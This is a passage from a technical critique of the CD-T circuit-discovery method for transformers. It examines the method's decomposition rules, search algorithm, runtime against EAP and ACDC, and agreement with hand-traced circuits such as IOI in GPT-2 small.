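The same happens to a source that changes only the keys. The LSTM counterpart is the product of a source gate with outside content, which the original rule and every set in GCD's table leave in γ.

Transformers do use queries this way. The researchers who traced the IOI circuit by hand found that S-inhibition heads write to the last position of the sentence, where they change the queries of the name-mover heads. The name movers copy the answer, and the changed queries steer them away from the repeated name. When Hsu and colleagues measured which heads were relevant to the name movers at that position, the S-inhibition heads ranked near the top, along with some other heads. By the printed equations, however, that score cannot include this effect on the queries. If the source writes only at the last position, it adds nothing to the keys and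 values of the names earlier in the sentence, so all its β in the name mover comes from what the name mover reads at the last position.

One way round this is to make the later head's query the target instead of its output. In the numerical example, the query has a β of 1, so the source becomes visible. Hsu and colleagues tried queries, keys and values as targets on IOI and found the plots qualitatively similar to those for head outputs. They suggest this is because CD-T passes relevance from these vectors to the head's output. The query-only example shows that this cannot be true in general. More likely, heads that write strongly to a position tend to contribute to everything a later head computes there, including the values as well as the query. If so, the S-inhibition heads ranked highest partly because of this correlation, which may not hold in other circuits.

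### In what sense there are "no approximations"

Hsu and colleagues write that CD-T uses decomposition equations "with no approximations", and contrast it with edge attribution patching (EAP). The claim is fair if it concerns the arithmetic, because CD-T takes no gradient and fits no model, and the output of its equations equals the real activation except for rounding.

But EAP is an approximation *to* something, namely the change in the output when one patches an edge, and Syed and colleagues could measure how far off it was. The corresponding quantity for CD-T is the change in the target when the source's output becomes its average. After all, that is what the starting split into $a_x(s) - \mu(s)$ and $\mu(s)$ imitates. Here it is next to β for the three small cases:

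| Case | β, July 2024 | β, ICLR 2025 | Change on removing the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source and rest symmetric | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Source supplies only a value, ten positions | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Source changes only the query | 0 | 0 | 0.150 |

So although γ equals the mean at the source, downstream it differs from what a mean-ablated network would compute. In the query-only case, γ is 0.881, while the ablated head would output 0.731.

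The July 2024 rule calculates exactly what would change if the attention weights stayed fixed, while the ICLR rule closely approximates what the attention layer would compute if β were its entire input. Jin and colleagues objected to feeding a model an isolated phrase. Their objection applies with some force to the ICLR rule, since a residual stream that contains only one head's deviation from its mean is an even stranger input.

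Saphra and Lopez called the LSTM version an "approximation", and that is the safer word for transformers too. The size of the error in a real network would not be hard to measure. For each head, one could compute β at the output, mean-ablate the head, and plot β against the resulting change in the output. Hsu and colleagues ablate whole circuits but do not report this comparison for individual heads.

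### When the two parts have opposite signs

The rules don't keep β and γ small. A unit with an activation of 1 might have a β of 50 and a γ of −49, and later layers can multiply both. Layer normalisation keeps the real activation, which is the sum of β and γ, within a reasonable range, but it doesn't limit either part. If the parts grow large enough, the sum is lost to rounding. Near ten million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 1 apart, so two parts of that size couldn't add up to an activation of 0.3.

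To prevent this, Hsu and colleagues add a correction, described in an appendix. Where an entry of β and the matching entry of γ have opposite signs, they set one to zero and the other to the sum of the two, which keeps the total unchanged. They don't specify which becomes zero, but presumably it is the one smaller in magnitude. A β of 50 and a γ of −49 would then become 1 and 0, and a β of −2 and a γ of 5 would become 0 and 3. Zeroing γ instead in the second case would credit the source with +3 when it had contributed −2.

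In the second case, the source lowered the entry from 5 to 3, but after the correction it gets no credit for doing so. This is not rare. If the signs of the source's contributions are unrelated to those of the rest, they will disagree in about half the entries. Since one head's β is usually much smaller than γ, the correction would set β to zero in nearly all of those. How much of β is lost depends on where in the network the correction applies, which Hsu and colleagues don't state.

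Hsu and colleagues report that CD-T is especially good at finding heads that work against the right answer, even though one might expect the correction to hide them. Such a head lowers one logit relative to another. Each logit depends on a weighted sum of hundreds of entries in the residual stream, so the sign of a single entry is a poor guide to whether the head is helping.

For the same reason, though, the result depends on the coordinates in which the network stores its activations. In a stream with two entries, for example, suppose the source contributes (3, 0) and the rest contributes (0, 4). No signs conflict, so the correction does nothing. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the contributions into (2.12, 2.12) and (−2.83, 2.83), which describe the same two vectors. Now the first entries have opposite signs, and the correction reduces the source to (0, 2.12), which shortens it from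 3 to 2.12.

Resolving the conflicts just before adding a bias would have the side benefit of stopping the proportional bias rule from changing the ratio of β to γ.

### MLPs

A complete decomposition of GPT-2 or BERT also needs rules for the MLPs' activation function and for layer normalisation. Hsu and colleagues wrote in July 2024, and again in the ICLR version, that earlier work had provided rules for every module except self-attention. The ICLR version gives equations for linear maps and attention, and relies on the original CD paper and the ACD paper for the rest.

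For the activation function, that leaves a choice between the averaged rule and ACD's rule of passing β through alone. A third option is to credit the source with the change it makes when it arrives last, φ(β + γ) − φ(γ). GPT-2 uses the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below it. If a unit receives 2 from the source and −3 from the rest, its output is GELU(−1) = −0.159, and the three rules divide it like this:

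| Rule | β | γ |
|---|---|---|
| β through the function alone | 1.954 | −2.113 |
| Average over both orders | 0.900 | −1.059 |
| Source arrives last | −0.155 | −0.004 |

The three rules' results differ even in sign. The correction for opposite signs could make the choice of rule irrelevant here. If Hsu and colleagues apply it before the activation function, the inputs of 2 and −3 become 0 and −1, and all three rules assign zero to the source.

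The general principle in the ICLR version fits ACD's rule better, but the text does not specify which rule produced the published scores. Anyone reproducing them has to take the rule from the code Hsu and colleagues released in the CD_Circuit repository. The choice can affect the results for IOI and greater-than because the MLPs stay in the model and carry β forward, even though the circuits consist only of heads. The docstring completion results do not depend on the choice, since that model has no MLPs.

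### Layer normalisation

Neither of the two earlier papers has a rule for layer normalisation, so the claim that only attention was missing is wrong. This gap is larger than the one for MLPs. GPT-2 small normalises the residual stream 25 times, once before each attention layer, once before each MLP and once before the output. Even a last-layer head's direct path to the output passes through the final normalisation.

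The difficulty is the divisor, which depends on β and γ together. Kersten and colleagues did publish a rule in 2021. They normalise β by itself and let γ take the remainder:

$$\beta' = \mathrm{LN}(\beta) - \delta, \qquad \gamma' = \mathrm{LN}(\beta+\gamma) - \mathrm{LN}(\beta) + \delta$$

where δ is the learned offset, which this rule assigns to γ. They chose it so that no information from γ could enter β, which is also what the principle in the ICLR version would require. But normalising a vector by itself removes its size. Suppose the source contributes (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) to a stream and the rest contributes (3, −1, 1, −3). Leaving out the learned scale and offset, the first entry after normalisation is 3.1 / 2.33 = 1.33. The source's own standard deviation is 0.1, so this rule scales its contribution up to (1, −1, 1, −1) and credits it with 1.00 of the 1.33. A source a tenth as large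 would get the same 1.00.

The usual alternative, which Jin and colleagues chose for short phrases, is to divide both parts by the standard deviation of the whole vector. The source then gets 0.1 / 2.33 = 0.04, in proportion to what it contributed. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) calls this freezing of the standard deviation common practice in interpretability work, but an imperfect approximation. In this example, removing the source would also shrink the divisor from 2.33 to 2.24, so the first entry would rise from 1.333 to 1.342. The source's actual effect on that entry is therefore −0.009, while the frozen divisor gives it +0.043.

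The CD-T code probably divides β by the whole vector's standard deviation rather than normalising β separately, though the ICLR text does not confirm this. If β were normalised separately, each head's score would barely depend on how far its output was from the mean, and the method could hardly rank heads. Dividing by the whole vector's standard deviation would still be one more approximation in a method presented as having none.

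Researchers could now measure how much this choice matters. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* removed layer normalisation from all four sizes of GPT-2 by fine-tuning and released the resulting models. In these models, any mismatch between β and the effect of ablating a head would come from the rules for attention, biases and MLPs. The models are not identical to the originals, however, so their circuits may differ too.

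## The search for a circuit and what it costs

A single decomposition measures how much of one source reaches a target. To find a circuit, Hsu and colleagues repeat the measurement for every attention head and work backwards from the model's output. The ICLR version of their algorithm runs in rounds:

1. Make the model's output the first target.
2. For each head upstream of the targets, split its activation into its average and its deviation from the average, carry the split forward, and compute a relevance score from the β and γ that reach the targets.
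3. Divide each score by the average size of the scores in the same layer.
4. Keep the heads with the highest scores. In the main experiments this means the heads above some percentile between the 90th and the 99th.
5. Drop any of these heads whose removal improves the circuit's performance on the task.
6. Stop if the circuit now performs well enough, or no better than it did after the previous round. Otherwise, make the remaining new heads the targets and go back to step 2.

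The search also ends when no heads are left upstream of the targets. To measure a circuit's performance, Hsu's group ablates every head outside it and leaves all the MLPs in place.

The July 2024 algorithm was simpler. It kept a fixed number of heads in each round, never checked performance, and continued until it ran out of layers. Hsu and colleagues tried keeping one, three or six heads and chose six because the resulting circuits were more stable. They ran the search separately on each of 20 pathology reports and built the final circuit from the heads that appeared most often at each level.

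### The relevance score

In the first round, the target is the output, so the score can be the task's success metric, computed on β alone. For IOI, this is β's logit for the correct name minus its logit for the repeated name.

From the second round on, the targets are attention heads. A head's output is a vector with no right or wrong answer attached, so the score measures only how large β is compared with γ:

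$$R(s,T) = \sum_{t \in T} \frac{\lVert \beta_t \rVert_1}{\lVert \gamma_t \rVert_1}$$

The L1 norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. If a source's β at some target is (0.6, −0.4) and γ is (2, 3), the score is 1/5 = 0.2. A β of (−0.6, 0.4) with the same γ also scores 0.2, although it pushes the target in the opposite direction.

Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the score has no sign. They argue that the missing sign makes heads with a strong negative effect easy to find, and that it does little harm in practice because the pruning step can remove heads that hurt performance. In the first round, the task's measure does have a sign, so picking the highest values, as the printed algorithm does, would pass over any head that lowers the correct answer's score. But on IOI the first round found the negative name movers, which lower that score, so the ranking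 there presumably used absolute values too.

The score also stops measuring relevance to the task after the first round, which a sign alone would not fix. A source can score highly by sending a later head a lot of information unrelated to the answer. The random-name averages limit this on IOI, but averages over ordinary text leave much more in β. Nur'aini and colleagues warn that the unsigned score can select heads whose large contributions are irrelevant to the task or oppose the correct label, and they replace it with a signed score.

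The sum over targets also does not weight targets by importance, so a source that supplies a crucial head gets no more credit than one that supplies a head that was barely selected. Since each term is a ratio, a target with a small γ can dominate the total.

### Dividing by the layer average

Hsu's group found that scores from different layers differed in typical size, which they attribute to the numerical effects of carrying the split through the network. Dividing each score by its layer's average puts the layers on a similar scale, but it also means that heads are ranked by their scores relative to others in the same layer. Suppose four heads in one layer each score 10, while the heads in another layer score 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. After the division, the first four score 1 each and the head that scored 0.9 scores 3. The search would select that head first, even though its original score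 was less than a tenth of theirs.

The division makes the algorithm favour heads that stand out within their layer. This is an improvement if the differences between layers are numerical artefacts. But if one layer really contributes most of the effect, and its heads contribute equally, the division hides that layer's importance.

### A toy search

An example model has three layers of three heads each, named 1a to 3c. Its logit difference on some task is 3.0, which falls to 0 when all the heads are ablated. In each round, the search keeps the two heads with the largest normalised scores.

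In the first round, the scores at the output are:

| Layer | Scores of heads a, b, c | Average size | Size after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0, −2.1, 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.67, 1.17, 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.22, 0.20, 0.18 | 0.20 | 1.10, 1.00, 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |

The search selects heads 3a and 3b. Head 2a ranks a close third, although its raw score is about a tenth of 3b's. With everything else ablated, the two heads give a logit difference of 0.4. Removing 3b raises the difference to 0.6, so the pruning step drops 3b, and 3a becomes the next target.

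Six heads are upstream of 3a. When 2a is the source, the L1 norms of β and γ at 3a are 4 and 8, so 2a scores 0.5. The other two heads in its layer score 0.05 each. Dividing by the layer average of 0.2 gives 2a a normalised score of 2.5. In layer 1 the scores are 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02, so 1a's normalised score is 1.5. The search adds 2a and 1a, and the logit difference rises to 2.4.

Now 2a and 1a are the targets. Only the layer 1 heads are upstream of 2a, and nothing is upstream of 1a. Dividing the scores of 0.30, 0.24 and 0.06 by their mean gives 1.5, 1.2 and 0.3. Head 1a is already in the circuit, so 1b is the only new head. The circuit of 3a, 2a, 1a and 1b has a logit difference of 3.1, which is close enough to the model's 3.0 for the search to stop.

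The result performs like the full model but leaves out 3b, which is active in the model and works against the right answer. This is a consequence of pruning for performance. A method meant to reproduce the model's behaviour should keep such a head, while a method meant to get the best score from few heads should remove it. (As printed, the algorithm adds heads to the circuit before pruning and never takes the pruned ones out again, which is probably a slip.)

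The stopping rule could also end the search too early. In the example, 3a had an effect by itself. On IOI, the name movers depend on other heads to steer them away from the repeated name, and with those heads ablated they may favour neither name. The first round would then add nothing to the logit difference, and the rule, taken literally, would end the search there. Pruning has a similar problem, since a head can look useless or even harmful while the heads whose output it uses are still ablated. Hsu's group doesn't discuss this, and someone searching on a new task might want to run a few rounds before applying the rule.

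### What the user still has to set

Hsu and colleagues describe the method as automatic. It does automate the scoring, but the user has to choose:

- the prompts, how many to average over (they suggest 10 to 100), and a measure of performance
- the reference set for the averages
- whether a source is a whole head or a head at one position in the text
- how many heads to keep in each round
- how to prune, and what performance is good enough to stop

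The hardest choice seems to be how many heads to keep. Hsu's group did not find a rule that works in every case, because the distribution of scores varies so much, and they list a fixed number, a fixed fraction and automatic outlier detection as options. In the first round on GPT-2 small, a cutoff at the 90th percentile keeps about 14 of the 144 heads, and one at the 99th keeps one or two. Hsu's group also describe pruning in two different ways. Their algorithm removes heads when that improves performance, but their text describes removing those with the least impact, up to a threshold. They concede that tuning both the number of heads and the pruning took some effort.

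Their most detailed analysis of IOI was also partly manual. To decide which positions to examine after the first round, they followed the researchers who had traced the circuit by hand.

### What "one pass" means

In their July 2024 paper, Hsu's group reported that CD-T can measure a source's effect on its targets in one inference run, so each source needs its own run. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so the first round needs 144 decompositions per example. The group used 25 examples to find the IOI circuit and 100 for greater-than, which comes to 3,600 and 14,400 first-round decompositions. If each head counts as a separate source at each position in a 15-token prompt, the first round needs 144 × 15 = 2,160 decompositions per example.

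According to Hsu and colleagues, one decomposition takes about as much computation as one forward pass, and often less. The activations before the source are the same every time, so the program can store them, and it can skip everything after the last target. A head in the last layer of GPT-2 small then needs only a small part of a pass, and the average over all the heads is about half. A program that has stored the ordinary activations can also avoid doubling the computation by passing only β through the weight matrices, since γ is always the ordinary activation minus β.

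The printed algorithm unnecessarily repeats the decompositions in every round. β passes through every later head on its way from a source to the output, and the later rounds use its size at those heads. A program that recorded the β and γ norms at each head could do the whole search with the first 144 decompositions per example. Only the performance checks would require more runs of the model.

By Hsu's count, path patching takes two runs per source. The first run ablates the source and records how the target heads change. The second puts the changed activations into an otherwise ordinary run and measures the effect on the output. CD-T saves a run mostly because it leaves out the second one. It scores a target head by the size of β there, without checking whether that part of the head's activation affects the output. Path patching would also take one run per source if it stopped after the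 first run and measured the size of the change in the target heads.

Ordinary mean ablation is an even closer comparison. Replacing one head with its average and measuring the output needs only a single run, so the 144 ablations for a first round would take about as much compute as 144 decompositions. They would also give the actual change in the output, whereas β depends on the rules for splitting. CD-T's practical advantage over ablation is that the same run also shows how much of the source reaches each later head, separately from what other sources contribute.

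### Measured times

Hsu's group has published two sets of timings. The first is for one level of the circuit in the BERT model that classifies pathology reports:

| Method | Time for one level |
|---|---|
| CD-T | 1:52:20 |
| Path patching | 3:37:26 |

Path patching took 1.94 times as long, about what one would expect from two runs per source against one.

The measured time is almost two hours because the search treated each of the model's 144 heads at each position as a separate source. Hsu and colleagues say that the 30 heads in their circuit make up 0.04% of the heads in the model, although 30 out of 144 would be 21%. The 0.04% figure is correct if each head counts once for each of the 512 positions that BERT can process, which gives 73,728 possible sources. If the measured time is for a single report, each decomposition took about 0.09 seconds. The circuit has five levels of six heads,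 so a full search could take up to nine hours per report, and Hsu and colleagues repeated it for 20 reports.

At 0.09 seconds each, 144 whole heads would take 13 seconds. This fits the second set of timings, from the ICLR version, in which CD-T takes seconds and ACDC often takes hours on an A100 graphics processor. EAP takes about as long as CD-T. These timings are averaged over runs with different thresholds and appear only as points on a plot with a logarithmic time axis.

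The ICLR abstract says that CD-T can find circuits made of heads at specific positions and that it cuts the runtime from hours to seconds, but the timed runs did not separate positions, because EAP as published doesn't do this and ACDC would have taken too long. Separating positions in a 15-token prompt would give CD-T 15 times as many sources. That may still be manageable for short prompts, but for long documents the nearly two hours per level in the first paper is a better guide to the runtime.

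ACDC is slow for a different reason. The result of each edge test depends on which edges it has already deleted, so the tests can't run in parallel. CD-T's decompositions within a round are independent and can share a batch. At a tenth of a second per test, ACDC would take 53 minutes to test the roughly 32,000 edges that Conmy and colleagues count in GPT-2 small, and it would have to start again for each new threshold. ACDC tests each edge once, so the number of forward passes grows at most with the square of the number of nodes. Syed and colleagues mistakenly write that it grows exponentially.

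Hsu's group also says it ran both rival methods on nodes instead of edges, to match CD-T. If that meant one test per head, ACDC would need only 144 tests and should not take hours. Perhaps the software still tested edges and the group converted the results afterwards, but the paper doesn't explain this.

### Why EAP is fast

EAP doesn't need a separate run for each source. It builds on *Attribution Patching*, a 2023 post by Neel Nanda, which showed how to estimate every possible patch between two prompts from two forward passes and one backward pass. The method multiplies the change in each activation between the forward passes by its gradient from the backward pass.

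Syed and colleagues extend this to edges. The input to a component is the sum of everything that earlier components wrote to the residual stream, so the gradient is the same for all the edges that end there. Suppose the gradient at one head's query input is (0.5, −1). If the altered prompt changes one earlier head's output by (2, 0) and another's by (0, 0.3), the estimated effects of those two edges are 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 and −1 × 0.3 = −0.3. Estimating each further edge takes one more such multiplication and no further run of the model.

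CD-T and EAP therefore work in opposite directions. A decomposition computes one source's contribution to every later target, while a backward pass computes the sensitivity of one target, the task score, to every earlier source. Finding which of many heads affect a single output takes one backward pass or many decompositions. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so EAP needs roughly the computation of four forward passes per example. CD-T's first round needs that of about 70, even with stored activations. The two methods take similar times on GPT-2 small probably because the model is so small that both finish quickly.

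The gradient also has a separate value at every position, so splitting EAP's head scores by position would take almost no extra computation. Hsu's group is right that the published version doesn't do this, but CD-T uses much more computation to get the same detail.

EAP has a restriction that CD-T avoids. It scores every edge as zero when the gradient is zero. This happens with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how far a circuit's predictions are from the full model's. The divergence is never negative and is zero when nothing has been patched, so the unpatched model is at a minimum, where the gradient is zero. Syed and colleagues use measures such as the logit difference instead.

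### Larger models and more examples

All of these timings come from models with at most 144 heads. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) counts 2,041 edges in GPT-2 small, using a coarser graph than Conmy's, and 43,993 in Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters. A method that tests edges one at a time would need about 22 times as many tests on Qwen3-4B as on GPT-2 small.

The amount of computation CD-T needs depends on the number of heads. Qwen3-4B has 1,152 heads, eight times as many as GPT-2 small, and each pass takes about 32 times as much computation because the model has about 32 times as many parameters. For prompts of the same length, CD-T's first round would therefore need roughly 256 times as much computation per example as on GPT-2 small, while EAP would need about 32 times as much. The methods' similar runtimes on GPT-2 small therefore don't show which would be practical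 on a model of this size.

The comparison might change if memory is considered as well as speed. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) timed several methods on the same tasks, but did not include CD-T. EAP was the fastest. The paper's own method took under six minutes, and two others took close to 50 minutes each. But EAP used more than ten times as much memory as the paper's method, because the program loaded the whole dataset as a single batch. Smaller batches would reduce that. CD-T may run on hardware that lacks the memory to compute gradients, because it doesn't need a backward pass and, according to Hsu and colleagues, one decomposition uses less than three times the memory of a forward pass. They did not publish memory measurements.

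The computation CD-T requires also grows in proportion to the number of examples. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) presents a method that learns which edges to keep and runs it on up to 100,000 examples, where it was faster than ACDC and EAP. ACDC's circuits clearly improved with more examples, but its runtime became prohibitive. On a dataset of that size, CD-T would need 14.4 million decompositions for the first round. Hsu's group reports stable results with 10 to 100 examples, which may be enough for tasks whose prompts follow a few templates, but more varied text would probably need more.

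## Comparison with circuits found by hand

For three tasks, Hsu and colleagues check the heads that the CD-T search returns against circuits that other researchers had already traced by hand.

### The three tasks

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. They generated prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 prompts, the model preferred the correct name to the repeated one 99.3% of the time, by an average of 3.56 logits. (*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task, reports an accuracy of only 79.7%, presumably because it requires the correct name to beat every other token and not just the other name.)

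The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that the name has occurred before. The induction heads rely on previous-token heads, which have copied information about the first "John" to the word after it. At the last word of the prompt, S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) use this information to change the queries of the name-mover heads. The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two negative name movers make the correct answer less likely, and eight backup name movers contribute little until someone ablates the main ones.

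Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) also studied GPT-2 small in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, with prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Their circuit includes MLPs as well as heads, and they found that the last few MLPs raise the probability of the later years. CD-T's search covers only heads, so Hsu and colleagues took the eight heads from the manual circuit (5.1, 5.5, 6.1, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1, where 5.1 means head 1 in layer 5, counting from zero), put all the MLPs back, and used the result as the reference. They acknowledge that this differs from the circuit Hanna and colleagues found.

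The third task, docstring completion, uses a small model with four layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs, trained on ordinary text and Python code. The prompt is a Python function with a partly written description of its arguments. If the arguments are `load`, `size`, `files` and `last`, and the description has just covered `size`, the model should name `files` next. It gets this right 60 to 65% of the time, so Hsu and colleagues used only prompts it answered correctly. The circuit that Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak traced by hand in 2023 has eight heads: 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 1.2, 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6.

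### What the 97% measures

Hsu and colleagues measure the overlap with ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen head from the manual circuit above a randomly chosen head from outside it. Random scores would give 50% on average, and a ranking that puts every head in the manual circuit above all the others gives 100%.

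Varying how many heads the method keeps traces out the curve. Each point shows the share of the manual heads that the method found and the share of other heads that it included by mistake. For CD-T, Hsu and colleagues varied the score cutoff in each round of the search from the 90th percentile to the 99th. They compared whole heads, without separating positions in the text.

CD-T's ROC AUC averages 97%. EAP did slightly worse than CD-T on greater-than and IOI, and ACDC was no better than the other methods on any task. Hsu and colleagues write in their abstract that CD-T outperforms both EAP and ACDC at recovering the manual circuits, but in the main text they claim an advantage over EAP on only two of the three tasks. They give no figures there for the individual tasks or for the size of the advantage, so readers have to estimate them from a plot.

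A method can score 97% ROC AUC and still make visible mistakes, because most heads lie outside the manual circuits. Greater-than has 8 manual heads and 136 others, which makes 1,088 pairs of one manual head and one other head. If a method ranks four wrong heads first and all eight manual heads straight after them, it gets 4 × 8 = 32 pairs wrong, and its ROC AUC is still 97.1%. A circuit made of its top four heads would contain no manual heads.

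Precision is the share of the selected components that belong to the manual circuit. On the greater-than task, every edge ACDC selected belonged to the manual circuit, and Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC also recovered all five types of component in that circuit. Hsu and colleagues don't report precision for any of the three methods.

The range of settings also adds some uncertainty, because even the least selective search leaves out many heads, and part of the curve is therefore undetermined. If that search found 22 of the 26 IOI heads along with 12 others, the order of the 4 missing IOI heads relative to the 106 remaining non-IOI heads would be unknown. Those 424 pairs are 14% of the total. Drawing a straight line to the end of the curve counts half of them as correct, while a stricter convention counts none. The two scores differ by 7 percentage points, which could easily be more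 than the difference between CD-T and EAP. Hsu and colleagues don't explain how they completed the curve.

### The IOI circuit, role by role

An appendix compares the IOI circuits in more detail, using heads at specific positions in the prompt. The table compares the 26 heads found by hand with those that Hsu and colleagues name in their text.

| Role | Manual circuit | Named in the CD-T analysis | Not named |
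|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | none |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | 10.7, 11.10 | none |
| Backup name movers | 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 11.2, 11.9 | 10.2, 10.6, 10.10 | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 11.2, 11.9 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 7.3, 7.9, 8.10 | 8.6 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.1, 0.10 |
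| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | 4.11, with 2.2 close behind | none |

In total, the analysis found 17 of the 26 heads in the manual circuit, counting 2.2. It also found head 5.10, which is not in the manual circuit, at the position where it should have found 6.9. Other heads outside the manual circuit scored highly alongside the S-inhibition and previous-token heads, but Hsu and colleagues don't list them. They describe the overall agreement as significant but not perfect, which seems right.

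CD-T succeeds most clearly at finding the heads nearest the output. In the first round, it scored every head against the output and found all five of the name movers and negative name movers. When Wang and colleagues patched each head, these same five had the largest direct effects on the output.

In the later rounds, Hsu and colleagues took the positions to search partly from the manual analysis, so these rounds did not recover the circuit independently. They looked for heads relevant to the name movers at the last word, then for heads relevant to the S-inhibition heads at the second "John", and then for heads relevant to the induction heads at that position and at the word after the first "John". Working out that the computation passes through these positions was a large part of the original discovery. A fully automatic search would have had to score every head at every position to find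 the important ones.

Even when the position is known, there are many heads to choose from. For the S-inhibition heads, the candidates at the second "John" are the 96 heads in layers 0 to 7, seven of which are in the manual circuit. Hsu and colleagues name five heads there, and four of them are in the manual circuit. Five heads picked at random would include 0.36 of the seven on average, so chance is a poor explanation for the overlap. A more serious concern is that they read the heads off heat maps without a stated cutoff and knew in advance which heads they hoped to see.

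The ROC AUC doesn't have this problem because it comes from runs that ignored position. It is evidence that the automatic search ranks most of the manual heads highly. The other result suggests that a person who already knows where to look can use CD-T to retrace much of the manual analysis.

Hsu and colleagues attribute CD-T's higher ROC AUC to its ability to find negative and supporting heads, which they say other algorithms struggle with. The appendix they cite describes only the heads CD-T found and doesn't list the ones EAP or ACDC missed. Their explanation is plausible, since CD-T did find both negative name movers, but the published evidence isn't enough to test it.

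### Why S-inhibition heads scored highly

CD-T found three of the S-inhibition heads, which is surprising because Wang and colleagues identified these heads by patching only the path from each head into the name movers' queries, and CD-T's printed attention rule gives no credit for an effect on queries alone. The three heads must have scored through what the name movers read at the last word, where the S-inhibition heads write. In the actual model, though, the name movers put an average of 59% of their attention on the correct name, so the last word gets at most 41% on average.

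This route misses what the S-inhibition heads are known for. Wang and colleagues found that they send two signals, one about which name is repeated and one about where it first occurred. To separate the two, they patched in outputs from prompts where one or both signals were wrong. The logit difference was roughly

$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

where $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the correct position signal and −1 for an inverted one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is the same for the name signal, or 0 if the name is random. With both signals correct, the formula gives 3.30, fairly close to the real 3.55. With both inverted, it gives −3.30, and the model prefers "John". Both signals work by changing where the name movers attend.

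The results for the induction heads raise the same doubt. Two of them, 5.8 and 5.9, have blurred attention patterns, and Wang and colleagues found that they act through the S-inhibition heads' keys. CD-T found both, even though the attention rule assigns no contribution to a change in the keys alone either. But it missed 6.9, which acts through the values and should have been easier to find.

These results fit the earlier suggestion that CD-T's scores partly reflect how much a head writes at a given position. One way to test this is to compare the scores with the effects of patching queries, keys and values separately for every head, not only those in the manual circuit.

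### Errors in the published lists

The reference list that Hsu and colleagues print and used for IOI has 26 heads, but it wrongly includes 11.0, which is not in the manual circuit, and omits the negative name mover 11.10. Elsewhere in the same appendix, they correctly name 11.10 as a negative name mover that CD-T found. The ICLR version contains the same error.

If this is only a misprint, it doesn't affect the results. If the evaluation also used 11.0, it penalised methods for finding the right head. A method that ranked the 26 correct heads first would then score only about 97% to 98%, assuming that 11.0 came halfway down the rest of its ranking. Methods that ranked 11.10 near the top would lose the most, so the error would probably have lowered CD-T's score more than those of the other methods. The evaluation code would show which head was used.

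The docstring circuit is the only one of the three CD-T circuits that Hsu and colleagues print in full, and their list includes head 1.4 twice. Without the repeat, the list contains nine heads: 0.0, 0.1, 0.5, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 2.3, 3.0 and 3.6. Hsu and colleagues give the circuit's size as 31.3% of the model, which is 10 of its 32 heads. Either the second 1.4 is a misprint for another head, or they counted 1.4 twice when calculating the size.

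Five of the nine heads listed in CD-T's docstring circuit are in the manual circuit (0.5, 1.2, 1.4, 3.0 and 3.6). The list omits the other three manual heads and includes four that are not in the manual circuit. This overlap looks much less impressive than the average ROC AUC of 97%. If these nine heads were the top nine in CD-T's ranking, the docstring ROC AUC could be at most 94%, or 96% if the missing tenth head is a manual one. The average could still be 97%, but the other two tasks would need to average about 98%. The listed heads may not match the top of any one ranking, though, because the search also prunes heads to improve performance.

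The manual analysis also supports three of the four extra heads. Heimersheim and Janiak noticed that adding heads 0.1, 1.0 and 2.3 to their circuit improved it. CD-T found all three, so all of its nine heads except 0.0 are in this larger circuit of 11 heads. Hsu and colleagues used the smaller circuit as the reference, so the three heads count as errors in the ROC AUC.

### How good is the standard?

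The IOI circuit has stronger support than most explanations of a language model. Wang and colleagues used it to predict how to make the model fail. If the model finds the answer by looking for the name that isn't repeated, then repeating both names should confuse it. They added a sentence that mentions the correct name again, and the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of prompts, compared with 0.7% normally. When the extra sentence mentioned the other name instead, the error rate was 0.4%. (They admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.)

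But they also showed that the circuit is incomplete. If it contained everything the model uses for the task, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should have about the same effect. This held when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the sets that would produce the largest mismatch, they found some where the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09 logits, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The model therefore has ways of doing the task that involve heads outside the 26. When CD-T selects a head outside the circuit, such as 5.10, the comparison counts it as an error, but the model may use that head for the task.

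The boundary of the circuit is partly arbitrary as well. When Wang and colleagues ablated the three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They kept eight of these as backup name movers, using a 2% effect as the cutoff, which they call arbitrary. A different cutoff would have given a different reference list. The circuit has 26 heads in the preprint of *Interpretability in the Wild* but 28 in the abstract on the conference website.

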